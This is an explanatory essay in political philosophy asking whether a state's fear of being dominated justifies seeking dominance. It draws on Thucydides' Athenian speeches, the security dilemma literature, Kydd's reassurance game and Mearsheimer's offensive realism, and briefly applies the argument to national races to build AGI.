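# Whether fear of being dominated justifies seeking domination over others

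## What is the argument from fear to domination?

The argument from fear to domination, in international politics, is that a state that fears being dominated by a rival may seek power over that rival, or over every possible rival, first. The oldest clear statements of it are by Athenian speakers, in speeches that Thucydides set down in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, his account of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC). Thomas Hobbes included this kind of anticipation in his description of life without government, and a present-day school of theorists, the offensive realists, holds that great powers have good reason to seek as much power as they can get. More recently, some writers on advanced AI have applied the same reasoning to the race to build the most capable systems.

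With "us" standing for any state, the argument runs:

1. Other states may come to dominate us.
2. Nobody above us will prevent it.
3. Only our own dominance would reliably prevent it.
4. We may do what our safety requires.
5. So we may seek dominance.

The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. None of them contains the word "fear". Premise 1 is about danger, and fear doesn't always match the danger. A government can fear a harmless neighbour and feel safe beside a dangerous one. Premise 1 is also very weak as stated, since almost any strong state *may* come to dominate a weaker one, given enough time and luck.

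Premise 3 is much stronger. It combines the claim that dominance works as protection with the claim that nothing short of dominance works equally well. Much depends on how strictly we read "reliably", because a state that can live with a small chance of subjection has more options (allies, fortifications, a large enough army) than one that insists on no chance at all.

The premises also aren't specific to one state, so a rival state can make the same argument. The two cannot both succeed in dominating the other, and if either acts on the argument, it gives the other more reason to believe premise 1.

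### The terms

Premise 2 describes what theorists of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense need not be chaotic, and an anarchic world could be peaceful for long stretches. W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, describes the result as a self-help system, in which each state is responsible for its own survival. This is probably the least disputed of the four premises, since no world government exists. Theorists do disagree about how much allies and treaties can do without one, but that disagreement is about premise 3.

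Domination means holding power over others that they cannot check, whether or not the holder uses it against them. Republican political theorists, who treat freedom as the absence of a master, have developed this idea the most. Athens is a good test case because its envoys were proud of how gently it ruled. They pointed out that Athens let its allies' lawsuits go before impartial courts when it could have dispensed with courts, since "where force can be used, law is not needed". By this definition, that restraint affected only how badly the allies fared, not whether Athens dominated them.

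Hegemony is dominance over all other states in a region or in the world. The "dominance" in premise 3 could mean power over a single dangerous rival, which falls short of hegemony. But premise 1 refers to "other states" without limit, and a state that thinks any other state might dominate it will end up wanting hegemony.

The newest term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from writing on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) because the case for racing depends on it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. People who want a state to build AGI first usually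 assume that sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Even before taking over, the holder of such an advantage dominates others, in the sense just given, if they could not stop a takeover.

### The Athenian speeches

In 432 BC Sparta's allies met to complain about Athens. The Corinthians, who wanted war, described Athenian policy as "servitude accomplished for some of us, meditated for others", and blamed the Spartans for letting an enemy double in size "instead of crushing it in its infancy". At this meeting, at least, Athens's opponents were the first to argue from fear.

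Some Athenian envoys who were in Sparta on other business asked to reply. By their account, Athens had not taken its empire by force. The allies had asked it to take command after the Greeks drove back the Persian invasion and Sparta lost interest in finishing the war. Circumstances then forced Athens to expand its power, "fear being our principal motive, though honour and interest afterwards came in" (1.75). Eventually most of the allies hated Athens, some had revolted and been defeated, and Sparta had become suspicious. By then "it appeared no longer safe to give up our empire", because any ally that left would join Sparta. The envoys attributed the empire to Athens's position rather than to the Athenians' character, arguing that if the Spartans had kept the command, they would have become just as hated and faced the same choice between "a strong government and danger to yourselves" (1.76).

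In *Honour, Fear, and Benefit—In That Order*, the classicist Jeffrey Rusten argues that the envoys mean fear of Athens's own resentful allies, whom Sparta was ready to take in. Many readers have supposed they mean fear of Persia, and one well-known English translation adds the words "of Persia". If Rusten is right, the oldest version of the argument is an odd fit for premise 1, because Athens feared its allies as a result of already ruling them. Fear of Persia would have been a much more ordinary case of fearing a would-be master.

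Rusten also criticizes the theorists who took "fear, honour and interest" from this speech and made it a law about all states. Following Dan Tompkins, Rusten thinks Thucydides is describing motives peculiar to Athens, and that the Greek word translated as "fear" means something closer to reasoned apprehension than to fright.

In 430 BC Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, spoke to a city worn down by plague and invasion. In Thucydides' account, he begins by defending resistance. He says that war is the greatest of follies for people with a free choice, but that when the only alternatives are submission and a dangerous fight for independence, the one who refuses the danger deserves the blame. A little later (2.63), he warns that the Athenians now stand to lose their independence and also their empire, and that they face "danger from the animosities incurred in its exercise". He tells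 them the empire is a tyranny: "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is ...". He answers citizens who would prefer a quiet life that "the retiring and unambitious are never secure without vigorous protectors at their side". This comes close to premise 3, except that it allows a quiet state to be safe under somebody else's protection, which Pericles regards as a comfortable form of servitude.

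Alcibiades takes the argument furthest. In 415 BC this ambitious young general urged the assembly to send a fleet against Sicily, and Thucydides has him state the argument almost in its bare form: "if we cease to rule others, we are in danger of being ruled ourselves" (6.18). He adds that Athens "cannot fix the exact point at which our empire shall stop", so standing still is already dangerous, and that people facing a superior often strike first to prevent an attack. It is hard to judge how much of this is fear, because he also promises that victory in Sicily could make Athens master of all Greece. He concedes that Athens could safely do nothing if it changed its habits to match those of other states, but he dismisses that option.

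In Thucydides's account, an Athenian envoy named Euphemus, speaking in Sicily during that same campaign, gave two separate grounds for the empire. He said that Athens deserved to rule because of its services against Persia and that, "desert apart", it wanted strength against the Peloponnesians. Only the second ground would disappear if Athens were perfectly safe.

None of this settles what Thucydides thought. The *History* is full of paired speeches in which speakers argue opposite sides, and Korab-Karpowicz warns against inferring Thucydides' position from a few selected passages.

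### Explaining, excusing, justifying

A speaker who cites fear might be doing any of three things. The first is explaining why the state acted. Philosophers separate the reasons for which someone acts from the reasons that favour the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. His belief explains the killing but does not count in its favour, and would not even if it were true.

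In *A Plea for Excuses*, J. L. Austin describes two ways of answering blame. Justifying an act means denying that it was wrong, while excusing it means denying that the agent was responsible for it. The line is not perfectly sharp, and Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that people have found it hard to agree on where it lies, but it is clear enough to use here.

Within a few sentences, the Athenian envoys at Sparta use fear to explain their empire, to excuse it, and apparently to justify it. They explain it by calling fear "our principal motive". They excuse it by saying that Athens kept its empire "under the pressure of three of the strongest motives". When they add that nobody can quarrel with a people for looking after itself in great danger, they seem to deny that there was any wrong to excuse. The denial is plainer in the translation Hobbes made long before he wrote on politics,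 where the envoys find "no fault" in people who, when in danger, arrange things as well as they can for themselves. Rusten reads the passage mostly as an excuse. The Athenians had claimed to be better than other Greeks against Persia, but here they claim only to be no worse than anyone else.

According to The Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Thucydides*, the Athenians held that interest compels and excuses just as fear does. If they are right, a conqueror driven by greed is as blameless as one driven by fear, and fear is no longer a special excuse for domination.

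Premise 4 needs the third thing, a justification. An explanation gives nobody permission. An excuse grants that the act was wrong and looks back on it afterwards, so it is of little use to a government that is still deciding. Nor does a programme of supremacy that takes twenty years and a large budget look much like an act under compulsion. (Somebody might reply that a state with no alternative except subjugation really is compelled. Then everything depends on whether there was an alternative, and that is premise 3 again.)

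Two complications come from the philosophy of reasons. First, a reason for an act can be outweighed by reasons against it, so the danger in premise 1 might give a state *a* reason to seek dominance without showing that doing so is permissible, all things considered. Second, a fear can be reasonable but mistaken. A government that arms against a rival with no hostile plans may have read the evidence as well as anyone could. Philosophers disagree on whether what someone ought to do depends on all the facts or only on the facts within that person's reach. This question arises constantly for governments, which can seldom see a rival's intentions.

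### Prudence and morality

Premise 3 is a prudential claim about what keeps a state safe, while premise 4 is a moral claim about what a state may do to others for the sake of its safety. Either can be true without the other. Dominance might be the safest position even if no state has a right to it, and a state might have a right to seek dominance even if trying would be foolish. Pericles separates the two questions when he concedes that taking the empire may have been wrong and argues only that giving it up is dangerous.

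The same distinction between self-interest and morality applies to writing on AI races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the case for racing as a claim about national self-interest. They note that if morality counts everyone's interests, a moral case would also have to show that victory by this particular state would be much better for the world.

Some people try to defend premise 4 by claiming that states owe one another nothing, but this makes premises 1 to 3 irrelevant. At Melos, a small island that Athens invaded in 416 BC, the Athenian envoys asked the inhabitants to leave justice out of the discussion because it applies only between parties under equal compulsion. If they were right, premise 4 would be true even of a state in no danger. Anyone who thinks that fear makes a moral difference has already granted that states need some justification for ruling others. Korab-Karpowicz reports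 that the classical realists of the twentieth century, including Hans Morgenthau, accepted moral judgment of states but insisted that a good judgment considers consequences.

### From preventing to acquiring

Between two states, A and B, either A dominates B, B dominates A, or neither dominates the other. Premise 1 gives A a reason to avoid being dominated, but no reason to prefer dominating B to an outcome where neither dominates. The argument supports seeking dominance only because premise 3 rules out that last outcome as unreliable.

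A city can prevent others from dominating it without dominating them, as the envoys' own story shows. At Salamis in 480 BC, a coalition fleet of about four hundred ships, nearly two-thirds of them Athenian, stopped a Persian conquest before Athens had an empire. Pericles's speech presents the two aims together, and his audience moves from defending its independence to defending its rule over others. Alcibiades's sentence leaves out the possibility that a city neither rules nor submits.

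Modern writers can easily make the same slide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a widely read 2024 essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, warns that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and in the next sentence asks whether it can "maintain our preeminence over the authoritarian powers". Survival and preeminence may go together, but to show that they do, one would have to show that losing the lead means losing everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that much of what makes losing so terrible depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. Without one, the other states could at least jointly resist the winner and might catch up in time.

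Premise 1 raises the questions of how states that want only safety come to threaten each other, and how much of the danger a state sees comes from its own arming. Premise 3 claims that dominance protects and that nothing less will do. The record of states that sought or won dominance bears on the first claim, while the second depends on whether dominance is the only safe position. Advanced AI could strengthen premises 1 and 3 at the same time.

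Premise 4 raises the moral questions of whether a threat that may come later justifies acting now, and whether a defensive motive can justify holding power over others. Whether the dominant state would be a democracy also matters to this premise, since someone who denies that every frightened state may rule its neighbours could still make an exception for a good one. The remaining difficulty, where self-protection ends and supremacy begins, concerns the step from the premises to the conclusion. Weaker versions of all four premises might permit a great deal of armament, and perhaps some force, without permitting rule over anyone.

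## How do states that want only safety come to threaten each other?

Most of what a state can do to protect itself also makes it better at hurting others. An army strong enough to hold a border can often cross it, and a navy that keeps the sea lanes open for one country can close them to another. Householders rarely have this problem, because barring their windows doesn't threaten their neighbors. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses this contrast to introduce the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

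One of Jervis's examples is Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. Any navy of that size threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that Germany faced no corresponding risk from the British navy, because no naval victory could bring the British "any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the British one.

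The political scientist John Herz described this problem in 1950, nearly thirty years before Jervis took it up. He wrote about groups living in anarchy, each afraid that the others will attack, dominate or destroy it. Each gathers power to protect itself from the others, which makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and none of them ever has enough. This can happen even if none of them wants conquest. A year later the British historian Herbert Butterfield observed that a government feels its own fear vividly and knows that it means no harm, but can't feel the fear it causes in others and forgets that they can't see its intentions.

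Herz and Butterfield describe different mechanisms. In Herz's version, everybody might understand the situation perfectly and still arm, whereas better understanding would help in Butterfield's. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, calls the first a tragedy and the second a blunder, and he describes two kinds of blunder. Some leaders (he names Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tojo) wrongly believe that threats make others comply, and when a threat produces hostility they conclude that it was too mild. Others don't realise that they are threatening anyone. In 1950 the United States sent its forces towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, without seeing that China had a vital interest in keeping them away. A more honest history of one's own conduct might prevent that sort of mistake. It would not help a state in a tragic spiral, which already knows that its arms frighten its neighbours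 but sees no other way to be safe.

States can come to threaten each other even when they agree completely about goals. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave does better to chase a rabbit too, and voicing the suspicion spreads it. For states, catching the stag is mutual disarmament, and staying at one's post alone is being disarmed among armed rivals. States also face a difficulty that the hunters don't, because a peaceful government can't bind its successors. A rival that is sincere now may be dangerous in ten years.

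Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, of cooperating when the other side doesn't, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait and see. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that letting the Russians have the bomb first made catastrophe "all but certain". People who want to race to superintelligence reason much as those advocates did. A state also can't escape the problem by becoming strong enough to be invulnerable, because that strength would let it exploit others, so they will arm against it.

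### Attack, defence and the four worlds

Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma is depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own land.

The balance between attack and defence affects arms races. If half a unit of defence cancels one unit of attack, a state can restore its safety with 50 units after a rival adds 100, the rival answers with 25, and the race fades out. If cancelling one unit takes one and a half, the replies grow to 150, then 225, and so on. The balance also affects crises. Where striking first wins, a government that fears war has a reason to start one. Even Bismarck, who compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. Where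 defence wins, a frightened state fortifies its position and waits, which threatens nobody.

The other variable is whether governments can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. If they can, a security-seeking state buys the defensive kind and other security-seekers recognise it, while an aggressor gives warning when it buys what it needs for an attack. Fortifications are the clearest defensive example. Russia's broad-gauge railways are another, because they complicated supply both for any invader and for a Russian army attacking abroad.

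Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought it hopeless to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agrees with much of this, since defensive measures can help an aggressor. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops. Hitler built a line of forts, and his foreign minister expected the countries of central Europe to change their behavior once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany. Still, Jervis sides with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary at the time of the talks, who said that even when the line is blurred, practical people can agree on clear cases on either side of it.

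Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments can't tell offensive from defensive postures** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays. | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can probably find compatible policies. |
| **Governments can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, though aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and they get warning. | Doubly stable. |

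Jervis thinks that for most of history defence has had the advantage, but offensive and defensive arms have been hard to tell apart. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed that attack had the advantage, and they too saw little difference between the two kinds of arms. He says that if they had understood their own weapons, they would have seen that the two could be told apart and that trenches and machine guns made defence overwhelmingly strong. So the severity of the dilemma can depend for years on a mistaken belief, and a state may think attack is its only safe option when it has another.

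Rosato (2026) disputes that the dilemma varies this much, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete, whatever the state of military technology. A strong advantage for the attacker may also be less harmful than it looks. In the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence is strongly favoured, but their welfare falls and then rises as the attacker's advantage grows, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle. This result concerns states' welfare, including their spending on arms, and largely leaves in place Jervis's account of when they have reason to fear each other.

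### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the spiral model, each side arms out of fear and reads the other's arming as hostility. In the US Senate in 1949, for example, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the new NATO treaty gave any cause for fear to a nation that was not planning aggression. Acheson said it did not, and that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was itself evidence of Soviet guilt.

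In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) finds a gap in Jervis's version of the model. When a state arms and its rival responds, the response cancels the state's gain, but this doesn't explain why the state should end up worse off than before. One possible reason is that arming changes the rival's opinion of the state's motives. Glaser doubts that it should if security-seekers and expansionists would both have armed, because then arming is no evidence either way. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found that arming can still be some evidence of greed, as long as the rival thinks the state might already feel safe. A state that felt safe would have no defensive reason to arm, so a state that arms out of fear looks greedier than it is.

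In the rival account, the deterrence model, conflict comes from an expansionist state that meets too little resistance. On this view, such a state learns from concessions to ask for more, so its neighbours should arm, say clearly what they will fight for and keep their word.

The policy that each model recommends can make things worse if the other model is the right one. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for facing a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve, but that an insecure state calls for a more complicated approach. Extra troops on the border may stop an expansionist state, but they confirm a frightened neighbour's fears. Pulling troops back calms the frightened neighbour but may tempt an expansionist to move in. Unfortunately, the two kinds of state can look alike from outside, because both models predict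 that a rival will arm.

*Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) objects to an article in which Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen describe China, the United States and Taiwan as caught in a security dilemma. The paper agrees that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats. But it defines a security dilemma as involving a defensive-minded state, so most of the disagreement is about whether China's aims are defensive.

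People may also come to the question with a bias. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combine a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American officials in the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They conclude that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They see the instinct as a sensible adaptation to dangers in our evolutionary past, so their finding doesn't show that the deterrence model is wrong in any given case. But it suggests that a government deciding in a hurry will lean towards that model, whatever kind of rival it faces.

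### 1914 and the 1930s

The usual example of a spiral is 1914, and the usual example of failed deterrence is the 1930s. Both fit reasonably well, though not in every detail.

Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, and European leaders expected the next war to be the same. So governments recruited allies in advance and reacted sharply to one another's arms budgets. Each side believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and perhaps win outright. Germany's position between France and Russia made this worse. Jervis argues that even a Germany that wanted only to keep what it had would almost have needed something like the Schlieffen Plan, its plan to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. But if Germany could beat its neighbours one at a time, it could dominate the continent, so France and Russia had to deny it this ability, which left Germany less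 safe.

Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbour, and at the outbreak of war each navy prepared to defend itself. The same governments in the same crisis behaved differently where they believed that defence was stronger, roughly as Jervis's theory predicts.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is an imperfect test of the spiral model, though. Historians still dispute how far German leaders wanted the war, and Fritz Fischer argued that they used it to pursue world power. Jervis calls German policy ill-chosen and concedes that his theory can't easily explain how the same powers had got through several earlier crises without fighting. He also thinks it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany was seeking expansion or security, because its leaders believed that attacking had the advantage and so saw the same war as the best route to both.

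After 1918, the British came to see the First World War as a mistake that skilful conciliation could have avoided. They also expected defence to stay dominant, so restraint seemed safe. When Hitler came to power, they were predisposed to believe that his grievances were limited and legitimate. Jervis judges that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler's. France, which feared Germany more, kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Jervis suspects that this created needless hostility in the 1920s. If he is right, firmness towards Germany was a mistake in the 1920s and conciliation was a mistake in the 1930s, after the regime had changed.

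Better evidence of Hitler's aims did eventually arrive. In January 1939, about six years into Hitler's rule, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. He had good reason to infer that Germany was arming beyond its defensive needs, but this kind of inference easily goes wrong. States underestimate how much they threaten others, so they also underestimate how many weapons a frightened neighbour might want.

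### Kydd's reassurance game

A state would escape much of this if it could find out whether its rival wanted security or expansion. Offensive realists, including John Mearsheimer, say that it never can, because a friendly gesture is either too risky for a security-seeking state to make or carries so little risk that an expansionist state would also make it, to lull its victim. Kydd tries to answer them with a game-theoretic model, which he develops most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

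There are two players, and each is either a security-seeker or an expansionist. Players know their own type but have only a probability that the other is a security-seeker, which Kydd calls trust. Both then choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the game into an experiment with these payoffs in dollars:

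| What happens | Security-seeker gets | Expansionist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The two types fear exploitation equally and differ only in whether they would rather cooperate with a cooperator or take advantage of one.

In a single round, an expansionist earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, so a security-seeker can expect cooperation only from another security-seeker. If a security-seeker trusts the other player to cooperate with probability *t*, cooperating has an expected value of *t*, because it is worth 1 if the other player cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth 0.67 if the other player cooperates and 0.33 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.67*t* + 0.33(1 − *t*), or 0.33 + 0.34*t*. Cooperating is therefore better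 whenever *t* is above one half.

If exploitation instead costs 10, the 0 in the security-seeker's column becomes −10. Cooperating is then worth *t* − 10(1 − *t*), defecting is worth the same as before, and the threshold for cooperating rises to 10.33/10.66, or about 97%. A government that was 95% sure of its rival's good intentions would do better to defect. If the rival had the same payoffs and the same doubt, it would defect too, and two harmless states would end up armed against each other without either having made a mistake. This is the tragedy Herz described, and it shows why the size of a feared loss can matter more than its likelihood.

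Defecting in this game, though, means arming or refusing to disarm. The game has no move for dominating the other player, and the payoff of 0.33 is for two armed states, neither of which rules the other. The 97% threshold is therefore a strong argument for staying on guard, but it does not by itself support seeking supremacy. That would still require premise 3, which the game doesn't test.

Kydd extended the game to two rounds with different stakes. A factor, α, multiplies the first round's payoffs, so when α = 0.2 the first round is worth a fifth as much as the second. Between rounds, each player sees what the other did and revises its trust.

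An expansionist now has a reason to bluff by cooperating in the first round. This lowers its payoff by 0.33α, whatever the other player does. If the other player is a security-seeker and falls for the bluff, the expansionist gets 1 in the second round instead of 0.33. It gains this extra 0.67 with probability *t*, so bluffing is worthwhile only while α is below about 2*t*. If trust, *t*, is one in three, bluffing stops being worthwhile once the first round is worth more than two-thirds as much as the second.

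For a security-seeker with the same trust of one in three, cooperating in the first round earns about 0.11α less on average than defecting, counting that round alone. But if both players are security-seekers, they learn this from each other's first moves, and each earns 1 in the second round instead of 0.33. A one-in-three chance of that gain is worth about 0.22, so cooperating is worthwhile as long as α is below about 2.

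When the first-round stakes, α, are between two-thirds and 2, security-seekers cooperate in the first round and expansionists don't, so a cooperative first move shows that the player is a security-seeker. This outcome, called a separating equilibrium, formalizes reassurance, a sacrifice a state makes to show that it does not intend to attack. When the stakes are lower, expansionists sometimes bluff by cooperating, so cooperation is weaker evidence of a player's type. When the stakes are higher, everyone defects because cooperating is too risky. If initial trust is fairly high and the first-round stakes are low, both types cooperate at first and expansionists defect in the second round.

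Kydd finds, surprisingly, that a separating range exists at every level of trust above zero. With these payoffs and trust below one half, the range runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), which is always larger. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a trust of 5% it runs from 0.10 to 0.11, so a government would have to judge the size of its first gesture, and the other side's view of that size, more precisely than real diplomacy probably allows.

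A state might signal that it wants only safety by cutting its forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or spending on weapons that are mainly good for defence. An expansionist state would lose more by doing these things, because it wants what it would be giving up.

### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They paired players at random, set the probability that each was a security-seeker at one-third, one-half or two-thirds, and varied α from 0.2 to 2. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and stated how sure they were. They earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

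Raising the stakes had the effects Kydd predicted. A partner's cooperative first move increased players' trust more when more money depended on it. This added trust was justified, because security-seekers made under 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But security-seekers became much less willing to cooperate when the first round was worth twice the second. Pairs of security-seekers therefore did best at intermediate stakes.

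In the laboratory, with a trust of one third and α between 0.4 and 1, 60–80% of the pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate in the second round. At two of the stakes in that range, perfectly rational players would all have succeeded. Even with a trust of two-thirds, the highest success rate was 54%. Trust therefore mattered a lot, although Kydd's theory predicts that it should matter little as long as somebody chooses the right opening stakes.

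Some of the failure to cooperate seems to come from unwarranted pessimism. Players defected 43.4% of the time in the first round when a rational security-seeker should have cooperated. With trust at two-thirds and α at 0.6, defecting had an expected payoff of 65 cents, compared with 91 for cooperating. Defectors also learned less about their partners. When a partner cooperated, defectors' trust rose by 0.189, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people habitually assume the worst and that anarchy doesn't force everyone to do so.

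Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers might behave more rationally than undergraduates playing for a dollar. But states also have more at stake, which gives them more reason for caution. A player who cooperated with a defector lost 33 cents compared with defecting, whereas a state that disarms beside an expansionist may lose its independence. If the payoff for cooperating with a defector had been −10, much of the caution in the laboratory would have been sound.

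### Taking the other side's perspective

If Butterfield was right, getting people to see themselves as their rivals do should help. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study of how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, lists perspective-taking and empathy among the suggested remedies for misperception. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, with more among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective did change which policies people preferred, but it often moved them towards escalation.

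Kertzer, Brutger and Quek report that perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or their goals. Landau-Wells's summary of the experiments in *Effort versus accuracy* (2024) adds that the same action by the other country could lead people who had tried to see its side either to escalate or to back off, depending on how they already viewed that country. A person who already thinks the rival is bent on expansion may imagine its point of view and conclude that it is ambitious. The average effect is also uncertain, because *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a later preprint that reanalyses survey and experimental data from both countries, finds that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation.

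Landau-Wells suggests that people may simply be bad at working out why others feel threatened. She asked some American respondents why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and asked others to guess the reasons that worried people would give. Respondents who thought the issue dangerous themselves guessed better than chance. The rest did no better than chance, even though they seem to have been trying. The respondents faced no deception by an adversary and no risk of war. A government that regards its own weapons as harmless is in a similar position to the unworried respondents when it tries to work out why those weapons frighten a neighbour.

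Reminding people of the circumstances that are supposed to ease the security dilemma doesn't obviously help. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran survey experiments in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They prompted respondents to consider the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that the dilemma affects both sides, and none of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and officials with access to intelligence might react differently.

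Growing stronger may not calm people. In experiments on Americans described in *The Damocles Delusion*, rising power made people perceive more threat than declining power did. The paper also analyzes American foreign-policy documents from the Cold War, in which a greater sense of US power went along with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents show only a correlation, and a real threat might have prompted officials to think about power. But if the experimental result holds for governments, a state that gains on its rival can't count on becoming less afraid of it.

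## Is dominance the only safe position for a state?

Premise 3 holds that only a state's own dominance would reliably protect it. Its best support comes from offensive realism, a theory that the political scientist John Mearsheimer set out at length in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Hans Morgenthau had traced the struggle for power to a human urge to dominate. Mearsheimer argues that even without such an urge, states that want to survive have good reason to seek hegemony because of the situation they are in.

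### From five assumptions to hegemony

Mearsheimer makes five assumptions, which Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, quotes before disputing three of them:

1. There is no government above states (anarchy).
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can ever be sure of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is a great power's primary goal, and it includes keeping its territory and running its own domestic politics.
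5. Great powers are rational, in that they understand their surroundings and think strategically about how to survive in them.

Any great power could hurt the others (assumption 2), and none can be sure that another won't want to (assumption 3). A victim has nobody to call for help (assumption 1). In an Athens lecture, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories* (2026), Mearsheimer compares this to dialling 911 and getting no answer. So great powers fear each other, and each has to look after itself.

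Mearsheimer, who once worked in US Air Force intelligence, recalls that its analysts could count Soviet missiles and divisions very well but never agreed on what Soviet leaders intended. Intentions are in people's heads and can change overnight. He assumes that states want above all to survive (assumption 4) and think strategically (assumption 5), so he expects them to watch the balance of power. Each state will want the largest lead it can get, since rivals are less likely to attack a much stronger state, and it will use opportunities to shift power from rivals to itself when the likely losses are acceptable.

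That argument supports seeking more power, which could still fall well short of hegemony. According to Snyder's (2002) review of *Tragedy*, *Mearsheimer's World*, Mearsheimer gives two reasons for not stopping short. It is hard to say how much power is enough, and what is enough today may be too little later. Hegemony leaves a margin for miscalculation and surprises, so in his view great powers see that their best course is to "achieve hegemony now".

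The twentieth century gives this argument some support. Mearsheimer notes in *War and International Politics* (2025) that the United States fought alongside China and the Soviet Union against Japan and Germany in 1945, but within a few years China and the Soviet Union had become its enemies, and Japan and Germany were becoming its friends. He also points to the harm China suffered because it was weak from the 1840s to the 1940s, a period it still remembers as its century of national humiliation.

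Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that hegemony is the *safest* position. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that every lesser position is unreliable. A government could agree that a hegemon would be safer than its own state and still reasonably think its state safe enough.

### Regional and global hegemony

Mearsheimer's reasoning implies that a state should want to dominate the whole world, but he thinks this is almost always impossible. In a short statement of his theory published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), he argues that projecting and sustaining power around the globe is too hard, and that even the United States is only a regional hegemon. Oceans are the main obstacle, because landing an army on a well-defended shore is very difficult. The other obstacle is rivals' nuclear weapons. Snyder reports one exception, a state with "a capability to devastate its rivals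 without fear of retaliation". This exception becomes important if advanced AI could provide such a capability.

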